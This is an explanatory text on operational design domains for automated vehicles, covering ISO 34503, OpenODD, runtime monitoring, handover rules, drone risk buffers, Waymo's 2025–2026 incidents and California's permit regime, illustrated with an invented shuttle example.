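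### How ISO 34503 organises conditions

SAE gives few details of what a domain should contain because the possible conditions vary so widely. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), provides a hierarchy of conditions and sets requirements for using them to specify a domain. It applies mainly to levels 3 and 4. The standard drew on an earlier British specification, PAS 1883, which the British standards body BSI has since rewritten as a guide to using ISO 34503 (BSI, 2025).

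ISO's draft standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) divides conditions into three branches. *Scenery elements*, such as lanes, signs, junctions and the road surface, stay in one place. *Environmental conditions* include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and data connections. *Dynamic elements* move, and include the vehicle itself. A bridge that opens for ships counts as scenery because its location stays the same even when its state changes.

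Each branch contains narrower attributes, and a domain that includes a broad attribute also includes everything below it. A domain that allows "rainfall" without qualification therefore allows a cloudburst. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, which the draft puts at less than 2.5 millimetres per hour, the domain has to specify that limit. Because leaving out detail makes a domain larger, an author who writes one in a hurry tends to include conditions the vehicle can't handle.

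ISO provides for three kinds of statement: inclusions, exclusions and conditionals. An inclusion might permit roundabouts, and an exclusion might rule out snow. A conditional links attributes, as in ISO's example of a vehicle that may travel at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h when it rains. A statement can also contain a time limit, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

Readers also need to know how to treat a condition that the domain does not mention. A permissive rule places it inside the domain, and a restrictive rule places it outside. The draft lets authors leave out attributes that are irrelevant to their system. If a domain does not mention fog, a reader cannot tell whether the author considered it irrelevant or forgot it, and the rule determines whether the vehicle may drive in fog.

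### A shuttle's domain as a test

A precise operational design domain makes it possible to determine whether current conditions fall inside or outside it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that earlier definitions used ambiguous terms and led to misunderstandings. Shakeri instead starts with a set of attributes, each with a data type, and builds the domain from statements about them. Rainfall, for example, is a number, while lighting could be one item from a fixed list.

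Take an invented low-speed shuttle that carries passengers around a town at level 4, with no driver. Its domain has five conditions:

| Attribute | ISO branch | Inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Street | Scenery | Any street on the shuttle's map |
| Shuttle's speed | Dynamic elements | At most 30 km/h |
| Rainfall | Environmental conditions | At most 2.5 mm/h |
| Lighting | Environmental conditions | Daylight, and lit or unlit streets at night |
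| Snow | Environmental conditions and scenery | None falling and none lying on the street |

The test joins the conditions with "and":

inside = (street is on the map) and (speed ≤ 30 km/h) and (rainfall ≤ 2.5 mm/h) and (lighting is daylight, lit or unlit) and (no snow)

At 25 km/h on a mapped, unlit street with 1 mm/h of rain and no snow, the shuttle is inside its domain. If the rain increases to 3 mm/h, the shuttle is outside it, although the other four conditions still hold. Slowing to 10 km/h does not compensate for the rain, because a single failed condition is enough to put the shuttle outside its domain. An average ALFUS score, by contrast, could hide one serious weakness.

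The lighting condition is always met, since it allows every kind of lighting on the list. But it still commits the manufacturer to a shuttle that can drive on unlit streets at night, so testers have to take it there.

Speed differs from the other attributes, such as rain, because the shuttle controls it. A shuttle travelling at 35 km/h has left its domain through its own action and can return by braking.

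SAE is less strict about the edge of the domain than this test. In one of its examples, a level 3 motorway feature requires clearly visible lane lines as part of its domain. The car crosses a short stretch of faded lines by using its map and following the vehicle ahead, and prompts the person to take over only when the lines stay obscured for longer. SAE does not necessarily count such a brief change as leaving the domain, and lets the system determine when fallback is necessary.

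This avoids stopping a car for every worn patch of paint. It also moves part of the limit into the software, where someone reading the domain's specification cannot see it. ISO's time limits are a better solution because they put the tolerance in writing. The manufacturer could allow the shuttle two minutes of rain above 2.5 mm/h, and an inspector could check whether it had stayed within that time. Without such a clause, the rainfall limit applies immediately.

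### The designed domain and the real one

BSI (2023), following ISO 34503, defines the *target operational domain* as the real-world conditions that a system may experience during its deployment. These may include conditions outside the ODD. For the shuttle, the target domain is the actual town, including January snow, summer cloudbursts and a new housing estate that is not yet on the map.

ISO calls the conditions a vehicle is experiencing at a given moment the *current operational domain*. The shuttle's test compares the current domain with the ODD while the shuttle is running. The comparison between the ODD and the target domain belongs before the shuttle enters service.

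Suppose snow lies in the town on 12 days in a typical year. If the council compares the shuttle's operational design domain with local conditions before buying it, it can learn that it will need replacement buses on those days. It can also ask the manufacturer to map the housing estate. If nobody makes the comparison, passengers will learn of the shuttle's limits when it stops running in the snow.

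The council might write its own domain into its requirements for suppliers. ISO allows customers and manufacturers to use different amounts of detail, which can cause misunderstandings. If the council asks for a shuttle that runs "in rain", the rule about broad attributes means it has asked for one that runs in all rain. The manufacturer's shuttle stops running when rainfall reaches 2.5 mm/h, so it does not meet the request, even if both sides thought they meant the same thing.

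ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or event in the target domain. It therefore asks for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

### Domains that software can read

ISO 34503 helps people write a domain, but a simulator or an onboard computer needs the domain in a fixed format. ASAM (2025), an association that develops standards for the car industry, provides one in OpenODD. The project began in August 2022, and ASAM released version 1.0.0, which is still current, on 3 April 2025.

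OpenODD consists of a data model and several formats for writing it down. Engineers can describe a domain in YAML (a simple text format), a spreadsheet, or the language ASAM's users write test scenarios in, and can translate between these formats. They can describe the target and current domains in the same way as the ODD, so a program can compare all three. Rules for including and excluding conditions are separate modules, which makes a long description easier to maintain.

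*VeriODD* (2025) shows how the inside-or-outside test can run automatically. The tool translates a domain from YAML into SMT-LIB, a language for solvers, which are programs that determine whether a set of logical statements can all be true. If the domain requires rainfall of at most 2.5 mm/h and the current rainfall is 3 mm/h, the two statements cannot both be true, so the shuttle is outside its domain. The paper also reports how long the tool took to check different numbers of current conditions against a small and a large domain. The tool was not yet fully aligned with the latest OpenODD format.

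A solver removes mistakes in the logic, which matter more as a domain grows to hundreds of statements, but it can't correct the measurements it receives. If the shuttle's rain sensor reports 1 mm/h during a downpour, the solver will give the wrong answer even though its logic is correct.

The full format is far too detailed for comparing vehicles, so Betz and colleagues condensed ISO's hierarchy into a short code. It gives the SAE level, followed by the country, road users, road type, environment, speed and any additional requirements. If the shuttle ran in Germany, its code would be `4 | DE | * | U | NR | v3 | mapped streets`. The star stands for all kinds of road user, U for urban roads, N for operation at night as well as by day, and R for wet as well as dry conditions.

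Such a code is convenient for a newspaper or a first comparison of products, but it would be too coarse to serve as a limit. Speed category v3 covers speeds from 25 km/h to just under 60 km/h, and the letter R covers rain of any intensity. Someone who relied on the code alone would think the shuttle was allowed to drive almost twice as fast as it is, and in much heavier rain.

### What testing can cover

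The meaning of a failed test depends on how the operational design domain is defined. SAE defines it as the conditions that a system is designed for, while the draft of ISO 34503 also describes it as the conditions in which the system can drive safely. If a shuttle's domain includes light rain and the shuttle hits a dummy pedestrian in that weather, the domain is still an accurate record of the design under SAE's definition, but it is wrong under ISO's description because the shuttle could not drive safely in those conditions. ISO's description is better suited to setting a limit, since a failed test then gives the manufacturer a reason to narrow the domain.

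ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. For example, testers could drive the shuttle in 2 mm/h of rain, increase the rain past 2.5 mm/h during a trip, and then try to start the shuttle in snow, which its system should prevent. ISO 34503 does not prescribe the test procedures.

Tests inside the domain quickly become numerous. Suppose the testers choose four values for each of five attributes:

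- **Street:** straight, bend, crossroads, roundabout
- **Speed:** 5, 10, 20, 30 km/h
- **Rainfall:** 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 mm/h
- **Lighting:** daylight, dusk, lit street at night, unlit street at night
- **Other road users:** none, cars, cyclists, pedestrians

This list includes road users instead of snow because the domain permits only one value for snow. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Ten such attributes would give 1,048,576.

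Testers need far fewer tests if they cover every *pair* of values instead. Any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, such as "roundabout and cyclists", so covering them takes at least 16 tests. Each test includes a value for all five attributes and therefore covers ten pairs, and a carefully chosen set of 16 tests covers all 160 pairs exactly once.

Those 16 tests leave out most combinations of three values, because any three attributes have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations and each test covers only one of them. The testers may have tried a pedestrian on an unlit street, a pedestrian in heavy rain, and heavy rain on an unlit street, without ever trying a pedestrian on an unlit street in heavy rain. With five attributes of four values each, covering every combination of three values takes 64 tests, and covering every combination of four takes 256.

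Sixteen tests may be enough to find faults that depend on two conditions, but they are probably too few for a camera that has to detect a person in the dark through rain. Even all 1,024 tests would cover only the chosen values. The shuttle would still be untested at 2 mm/h of rain, and a single success at 2.5 mm/h would not establish how often it would succeed in that much rain.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the same difficulty. Nobody can list every driving situation, so the paper first requires tests to cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. Car engineers often use classification trees for this, which split the possible inputs into branches much as the shuttle's testers did. The paper argues that domains are too complex for trees and proposes probabilistic models instead. These models can represent which conditions tend to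 occur together. They could help the shuttle's testers spend more time on common combinations, though rare combinations may still cause injuries.

### Missing attributes and vague limits

The shuttle's domain does not mention fog, so the five-condition test returns "inside" on a foggy evening, even when the cameras can see very little. In the short code from Betz and colleagues, fog is outside the domain unless the letter F appears. The two descriptions of the same shuttle give opposite answers only because they treat unlisted conditions differently.

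A restrictive rule works only for conditions that the hierarchy names, even though it seems the safer choice. No hierarchy can list every condition the shuttle might meet, such as a carnival procession in costumes that its cameras have never recorded. If every unlisted condition put the shuttle outside its domain, it could never operate.

Shared lists make people who specify a domain less likely to omit common conditions. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) offers one for fleets of level 4 vehicles, with definitions that manufacturers can use to explain their domains to public agencies. The lists keep changing, and *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), a study of how well AI models that process both images and text recognise a vehicle's conditions, used part of the ISO 34503 hierarchy and added concepts to describe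 complex scenes in enough detail. Other industries need different lists, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for farming.

An attribute listed in an operational design domain can still be too vague to test. One of SAE's example domains requires "fair weather conditions" and "optimal road maintenance conditions". Two engineers could disagree about whether a grey, windy afternoon is fair. ISO asks for an objective measurement for every attribute, which would settle most such disputes.

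A numerical limit can still be ambiguous. Suppose a shuttle may operate in rain of up to 2.5 mm/h, and 30 mm/h falls for four minutes of an otherwise dry hour. The total is 2 mm, so the hourly average is 2 mm/h and the shuttle is within its limit. Measured minute by minute, the same shower reaches 12 times the limit. The manufacturer has to specify the averaging period as well as the number, or the limit will depend on how the rain gauge is set up.

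### Conditions that depend on one another

The shuttle's test checks each attribute separately, but the attributes affect one another. Suppose that at 30 km/h the shuttle needs 9 metres to stop on a dry street and 12 metres on a wet one. On an unlit street, its cameras detect a pedestrian at 14 metres in dry weather but at only 10 metres in rain, which is too late to stop.

The shuttle can stop in time on a dry, unlit street, and probably also on a wet, lit one, because the cameras see further there. On a wet, unlit street it needs 12 metres to stop and has 10. It hits the pedestrian even though all five conditions hold and the test returns "inside".

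ISO's conditional statements are meant for such cases. The manufacturer could lower the speed limit to 20 km/h on wet, unlit streets, which would reduce the stopping distance to 8 metres or less. But someone must first know about the combination, and the 16 tests that cover every pair might not have included it. A domain written as a list of separate limits is easy to read and check, but it should be small enough that the worst permitted combination is still safe.

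### What a domain leaves out

A domain also specifies almost nothing about how the vehicle should behave. Apart from the speed limit, the shuttle's five conditions describe its surroundings. If the shuttle overtakes a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare on a dry, mapped street at 25 km/h, it is still inside its domain.

ISO deals with conduct in the test scenarios. A scenario combines a particular set of conditions with the behaviour of other road users, and may also specify what the vehicle should do. Testers choose that behaviour from a separate library. A manufacturer that gave an authority only the ODD would therefore omit the standard for judging how the vehicle overtakes.

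*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) tries to connect the two more systematically. It derives 21 driving behaviours from the layers of conditions that make up a domain and describes each in a common format. Four properties apply to every behaviour at once: safety, rule compliance, comfort and efficiency. Combining the behaviours with particular conditions produces families of test scenarios, each with pass/fail criteria.

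For the cyclist, such a criterion might be a minimum distance of 1.5 metres. According to the paper, hubs, where vehicles enter staging areas and dock, have the fewest benchmarks of any setting in commercial automated driving. The shuttle's domain includes its depot once the depot's lanes are on the map, but none of the five conditions specifies how the shuttle should park there.

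## How a system detects and responds to the edge of its domain

A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks, while a system operates, whether a stated condition, such as one of the shuttle's five, still holds. According to a summary of the draft of ISO 34503, monitoring requirements were outside the standard's scope, so under that draft a manufacturer could specify a domain in full without explaining how the vehicle would detect the domain's edge.

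### From a sensor reading to a stop

Suppose the shuttle is carrying passengers at 30 km/h when light rain turns into a downpour. Its domain ends at 2.5 mm/h, and leaving it takes five steps:

1. A sensor on the roof registers the drops.
2. Software estimates the rate of rainfall from several seconds of readings, so that a splash from a passing lorry does not count as a storm.
3. The monitor compares the estimate with the limit.
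4. The shuttle warns its passengers and its control room.
5. The shuttle looks for a place clear of traffic and stops there. In a car with a driver, the system would first try to hand over.

The manufacturer also has to specify what the monitor does when the sensor sends no reading. If the monitor keeps using the last value and the sensor fails on a dry day, the monitor will continue to register dry weather even when it rains. If it instead treats a missing value as outside the domain, a loose cable will stop the shuttle even in good weather. Stopping is safer on a quiet street, but less clearly so in the middle of a junction.

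### What a vehicle can measure and what it must infer

A vehicle can measure its speed from its wheels and its position from satellite signals and a map. Both measurements contain errors, but engineers can quantify them, for example as 0.5 km/h or 2 metres, and allow for them.

Software has to infer a construction zone from cones, signs, barriers and people in bright jackets, because no instrument detects one directly. This is difficult because no two sites look the same. Emergency scenes are just as difficult, because the significance of a vehicle depends on its surroundings. A fire engine parked across two lanes with a hose running from it means that the road is closed, while one parked outside its station has no bearing on passing traffic.

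When software infers a condition incorrectly, the monitor receives a wrong yes or no rather than a measurement that is off by a few metres. For example, if the software mistakes a line of cones for stray objects, it reports "no construction zone", and the monitor concludes that the vehicle is inside its domain, with no sign of the error. Engineers can instead make the software report a probability, and stop the vehicle when the probability of a construction zone exceeds, say, 30%. But the software can assign a very low probability to a real construction zone that looks unlike the examples it learned from.

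A measurement can sometimes replace the inference. If the road authority publishes the coordinates and times of planned closures, the shuttle can avoid them using only its position and a clock. This doesn't help with a burst water main or a crew that starts work an hour early.

### Delay, margins and needless stops

At 30 km/h the shuttle covers about 8.3 metres a second. If the rainfall estimate takes 12 seconds to reflect the downpour, the monitor takes 5 more seconds to confirm it, and the shuttle needs 3 seconds to choose a stopping place, it travels about 167 metres outside its domain in those 20 seconds. It then travels another 12 metres while braking on the wet street. At 10 km/h it would travel only about 56 metres during the same delay.

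Engineers can compensate with a safety margin, so that the monitor reacts before the condition reaches the limit. If rain in the town can intensify by 3 mm/h in a minute, it can intensify by 1 mm/h in 20 seconds. The monitor then has to react at 1.5 mm/h, or at 1.3 mm/h if the sensor may read 0.2 mm/h too low.

With that margin, the shuttle stays in its depot through an afternoon of steady rain at 2 mm/h, although its makers designed it to operate in such rain. A faster monitor would recover part of this lost operating range. If the delay were 8 seconds, the rain could increase by only 0.4 mm/h in that time, and the monitor could wait until the rain reached 1.9 mm/h before responding.

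When a system has to infer a condition, making it more sensitive reduces missed exits from its domain but increases needless stops. Suppose the shuttle meets an unannounced construction zone on 100 of every 10,000 trips. At one setting, its software recognises 90 of these zones and falsely reports one on 1% of the other 9,900 trips, resulting in 10 missed zones and 99 needless stops. At a more sensitive setting, it recognises 99 zones but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other trips, resulting in 1 missed zone and 495 needless stops.

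The shuttle therefore makes 44 needless stops for each additional zone it recognises. That trade-off is good if the shuttle can pull into a bus bay and only inconvenience a few passengers, but it may be bad on a fast road, where a stationary vehicle is itself a hazard.

### Handing over to a driver

If a driver is available, the vehicle can warn the driver to take over before it stops. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets times for this handover. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which are level 3 features for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes during its stopping manoeuvre.

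When the system must warn the driver depends on whether it could have identified the event in advance. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, the system must warn the driver early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or an approaching ambulance, it must warn the driver as soon as it detects the event.

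Within 4 seconds of starting the warning, the system must escalate it and, if the car is moving, add a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not take over, the car starts its stopping manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the warning began unless there is a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second. It travels 361 metres during a ten-second warning and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². If the driver never responds and the car does not slow down during the warning, it therefore needs about 524 metres to stop. The system can start its warning well over 524 metres before a motorway exit. But if the sensors detect roadworks at 200 metres, the car reaches them in less than 6 seconds, before the warning ends.

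The United Nations addresses this gap by requiring the system to keep driving throughout the warning. The system may slow the car, and it must brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. It therefore has to handle the first part of the roadworks even if the roadworks triggered the handover. A vehicle that can drive safely only up to the exact edge of its domain is not safe enough, because it will often detect the edge too late.

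The system has to monitor the driver as well as the road. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, it gives a separate warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must start the handover.

Manufacturers have to declare which types of situation will trigger a handover, and assessors can check that list. The handover times are precise, but they are all measured from when the system detects the situation, so the 10-second period does not start if the software fails to detect roadworks.

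### Layers of space around a drone

Drone regulators place their margins differently. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, publishes a method for assessing the risk of a drone operation, and JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) divides the space around a flight into layers:

- The *flight geography* is where the drone flies in normal operation.
- The *contingency volume* surrounds the flight geography. If the drone enters it, the situation is abnormal, and the crew must follow a procedure to bring the drone back.
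- The *ground risk buffer* is a strip of land around the area beneath the contingency volume. If the drone leaves the contingency volume, the crew has lost control of the operation and must start emergency procedures, which may include ending the flight. The drone should come down within this strip.

Slides from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, base the size of the contingency volume on the distance the drone flies while the crew reacts and the drone manoeuvres. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres a second, 50 metres above the ground. If it travels 20 metres during the 2 seconds its crew takes to react and needs another 30 metres to turn round, the contingency volume has to extend 50 metres beyond the flight geography, the area where the drone is supposed to fly. The Finnish regulator Traficom gives a 1:1 rule as a minimum for the ground risk buffer, meaning the buffer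 is as wide as the drone is high. This adds another 50 metres, so the operator has to take account of people up to 100 metres outside the flight geography.

As with the shuttle, the margin is speed multiplied by delay, plus the distance needed for the manoeuvre. In Britain, applicants must give the UK CAA, the civil aviation regulator, the coordinates of the volumes and explain how they determined the sizes. The layers make the margin visible, so an inspector can check a contingency volume on a map, which is not possible for a margin that exists only in a car's software. JARUS also tells authorities to watch for applicants who try to change which areas count as neighbouring by including land they do not intend to use.

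Layers suit drones because the limits of a flight are mostly positions, which a drone can measure. The shuttle's engineers could also use layers for rain. The shuttle could run normally up to 1.3 mm/h, finish its passengers' trips at a lower speed up to 2.5 mm/h, and stop immediately above that. The engineers could not set layers around accidents in advance, because they cannot know where accidents will happen.

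### The San Francisco power outage

A vehicle can fail near a limit of its domain for three reasons: the condition was outside the domain, the software failed to recognise the condition, or the vehicle was inside its domain and handled the condition badly. The repair depends on the reason, since better cameras will not help a vehicle that detected the problem and responded wrongly.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designs its cars to recognise dark signals and treat them as four-way stops, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe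 to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

A queue of requests to remote staff can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes, even though each car is following its instructions correctly. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors its actual ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

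By Waymo's account, dark signals were inside the domain and the cars recognised them, but the response depended on overloaded remote staff. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, similarly described an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have exposed the problem. The manufacturer could have written the missing condition into the domain, for example by requiring remote staff to answer within 30 seconds.

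The number of stranded cars is uncertain. SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The count of stoppages is more credible, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 cars would have been more than half of Waymo's fleet, which was spread over five metropolitan areas.

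The harm is better documented. SFCTA records at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

### The crowds of 4 July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, according to News Anyway. Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state's transport secretary that Waymo's cars had struggled with the growing traffic even before the display began. The broadcaster KQED quotes him as saying that by the end they had stopped in travel lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) adds that several cars ran out of charge and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

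This evening is hard to classify as a whole, partly because the public accounts come from the mayor and the press rather than a technical investigation. A car can measure its battery charge precisely, so the flat batteries suggest bad handling. With the lit firework, the failure was more likely one of recognition. The crowd could have been outside the domain only if Waymo had set a limit on crowd density, which is difficult to define and to measure from inside a crowd.

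Waymo could have anticipated the crowd without measuring it, however, because the date and place of the fireworks were public. The fireworks were a planned event under the UN regulation, and Waymo could have kept its cars off the surrounding streets from the afternoon onwards. Waymo responded to the criticism by saying that its cars had served other large events, including World Cup matches. That is evidence that the cars could handle crowds as such, though a stadium crowd may leave by routes that the city has prepared.

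### Construction zones on the freeway

The records are more exact for Waymo's freeway service, because US manufacturers must explain recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

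On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo says the May events happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A recognition failure gives the monitor wrong information, whereas a priority failure can send the car between the cones even when it has correctly detected the zone. The remedy addresses both by improving recognition, giving construction zones higher priority, and slowing the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down when the system is unsure is a sensible compromise between missing a zone and stopping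 needlessly.

The April events should have been easier to prevent. The closures were planned, so Waymo could have handled them using their scheduled locations and times.

Despite the repairs, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped its commercial freeway rides in every other market. It pointed out that the construction zone entries on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions.

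A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone may have avoided a collision because of where the workers happened to be standing. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that the department banned the cars from freeways after Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. The ban in effect put freeways outside the cars' domain because neither the company nor the state could rely on the cars to detect a more specific limit.

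### Emergency scenes

NHTSA (2026) rejected the reasoning a manufacturer might use to exclude emergency scenes from the domain on paper. In a letter to developers of driverless vehicles on 8 July, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called these failures a *functional insufficiency*, an engineering term for a design that is inadequate even when nothing in it has broken.

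The letter gives no dates or numbers. Its argument holds without them, but it can't support an estimate of how often these failures occur. An emergency can begin on any street in the domain while a car is driving along it. The car has to recognise the scene to stay out of it, so excluding emergencies from the domain requires the same perception as handling them. A car that recognises the scene but stops in the path of an ambulance has also failed, even if it detected the edge of its domain perfectly.

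Some of this burden could shift from the cars to the emergency services. According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials expect Waymo to comply with *geofences*, which are map boundaries marking areas that driverless cars should not enter, around emergency scenes. A geofence, like a published list of road closures, turns an inferred condition into a measured one. It still depends on quick communication, and officials complained that Waymo was slow to respond to the emergency services and other city staff, once taking almost an hour.

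### Floods and forecasts

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes a defect in how its cars respond to floods. On a faster road, a car that detects a flooded lane may slow down but not stop. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps while it developed a permanent remedy. Waymo therefore narrowed the domain to deal with a fault in the response.

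Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 18 November 2026, when they stopped at or in flooded streets and blocked traffic. Waymo paused its service there at about 11 a.m. Stopping at deep water is much better than driving into it, but the cars were already on the streets by then and had nowhere useful to go.

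Five days later, the company suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. because storms were forecast, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports. A weather forecast is a crude monitor because it covers a whole region and may be wrong, but it gives hours of warning instead of seconds, so the cars can wait in their depots. A false alarm leaves everyone in the area without service for a day.

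### When stopping does the harm

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian. A driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres), according to OccupySF's *'Stuck and Confused' Waymo Robotaxis Snarl San Francisco Traffic During Massive Blackout*. Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) traces the company's eventual closure to that decision.

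After this collision the car should have stayed where it was, because a woman was under it. The software had not detected her, and the car pulled over. Engineers design this kind of manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, and it is normally safer than stopping in a live lane.

In the power outage, staying put was the mistake, because a fire engine could not get past a car stopped at a dark junction, even though the car seemed to be in a stable, stopped state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for a narrower SAE definition of the minimal risk condition, so that not every kind of stop would qualify. He says a car waiting for remote help arguably belongs at level 3, not level 4, if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. SAE assigns levels by design intention, so a single bad stop would not change a car's level, but designing the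 car to routinely wait in traffic for help might.

"Always pull over" and "always stay put" are therefore both unsafe rules. The stopping manoeuvre has its own conditions: nobody is beneath or beside the car, emergency vehicles do not need the stopping place, and the car has enough charge to reach it. The car has to check these conditions with the same sensors and software that may have just failed.

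## How authorities use levels and domains to permit operation

California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways because the company needs a state permit to carry passengers without a driver. The permit covers where, when and in what conditions the cars may run. An operational design domain describes the conditions engineers built a system to operate in, and such a permit also makes it a limit that an authority can narrow.

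### From a declared domain to a permit in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for these permits on 28 April 2026. Under the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer drafts the domain. The manufacturer lists common conditions that its vehicles can't handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones, and describes how a vehicle reacts when it encounters one. It must also certify that it designed the vehicles so that they can't drive themselves outside the declared domain.

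If the shuttle's manufacturer applies, it must certify that the shuttle will not drive itself in rain heavier than 2.5 mm/h, rather than just state that the domain ends there. No manufacturer can fully guarantee that a vehicle will not drive itself in conditions that software must infer, such as construction zones. The rules partly allow for this by letting the manufacturer describe how the vehicle safely leaves autonomous mode when it meets such conditions.

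The main evidence is test driving on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". Most manufacturers need 50,000 miles, and makers of low-speed vehicles need 10,000. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles under a permit for testing with a driver and another 500,000 under a driverless testing permit, although many of these miles can be driven in other states.

The manufacturer also submits a year's records of collisions and other incidents, and a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The DMV may consult outside experts. It approves the application if the vehicles do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death, a threshold the rules do not quantify.

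The mileage is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose the shuttle drives 10,000 test miles and 1% of them are on wet, unlit streets, where it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian. If this fault causes one collision per 1,000 miles on such streets, the chance of a collision in those 100 miles is only about 10%, so a manufacturer could honestly meet the requirement without discovering the fault.

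The DMV, not the city, approves the domain. The manufacturer has to notify local authorities of the domain, the roads and the hours of operation.

A permit holder needs a new approval before it does any of the following:

- adds or changes an SAE level
- adds or changes a type of road
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- adds or changes a geographic area
- removes a condition from its list of restrictions
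- adds a make or model of vehicle
- changes the days or hours of operation

For most vehicles, the application for such a change requires 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

The speed threshold is lenient for a slow vehicle. Fifteen miles an hour is about 24 km/h, so the shuttle's manufacturer could raise its top speed from 30 to 54 km/h without triggering this requirement. At 54 km/h the shuttle would need at least 16 metres to stop on a dry street, but its cameras detect a pedestrian at only 14 metres on an unlit street. A percentage threshold would work better than a fixed number of miles per hour.

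In California, the manufacturer generally defines the operational design domain, but the state restricts where autonomous trucks may drive. They may use only specified routes, and the state keeps them off most local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the definition of a "direct route" should keep trucks from making unnecessary detours through residential areas.

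### What follows a breach

The California DMV can respond to a problem by restricting a permit instead of revoking it. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the department's powers. The DMV can also require a person on board. November's freeway ban on Waymo still let the company operate on its other streets.

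If the department finds an imminent hazard, a restriction takes effect at once. The manufacturer can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the manufacturer submits data on how it has corrected the problem. A suspension without an urgent reason normally requires 30 days' notice.

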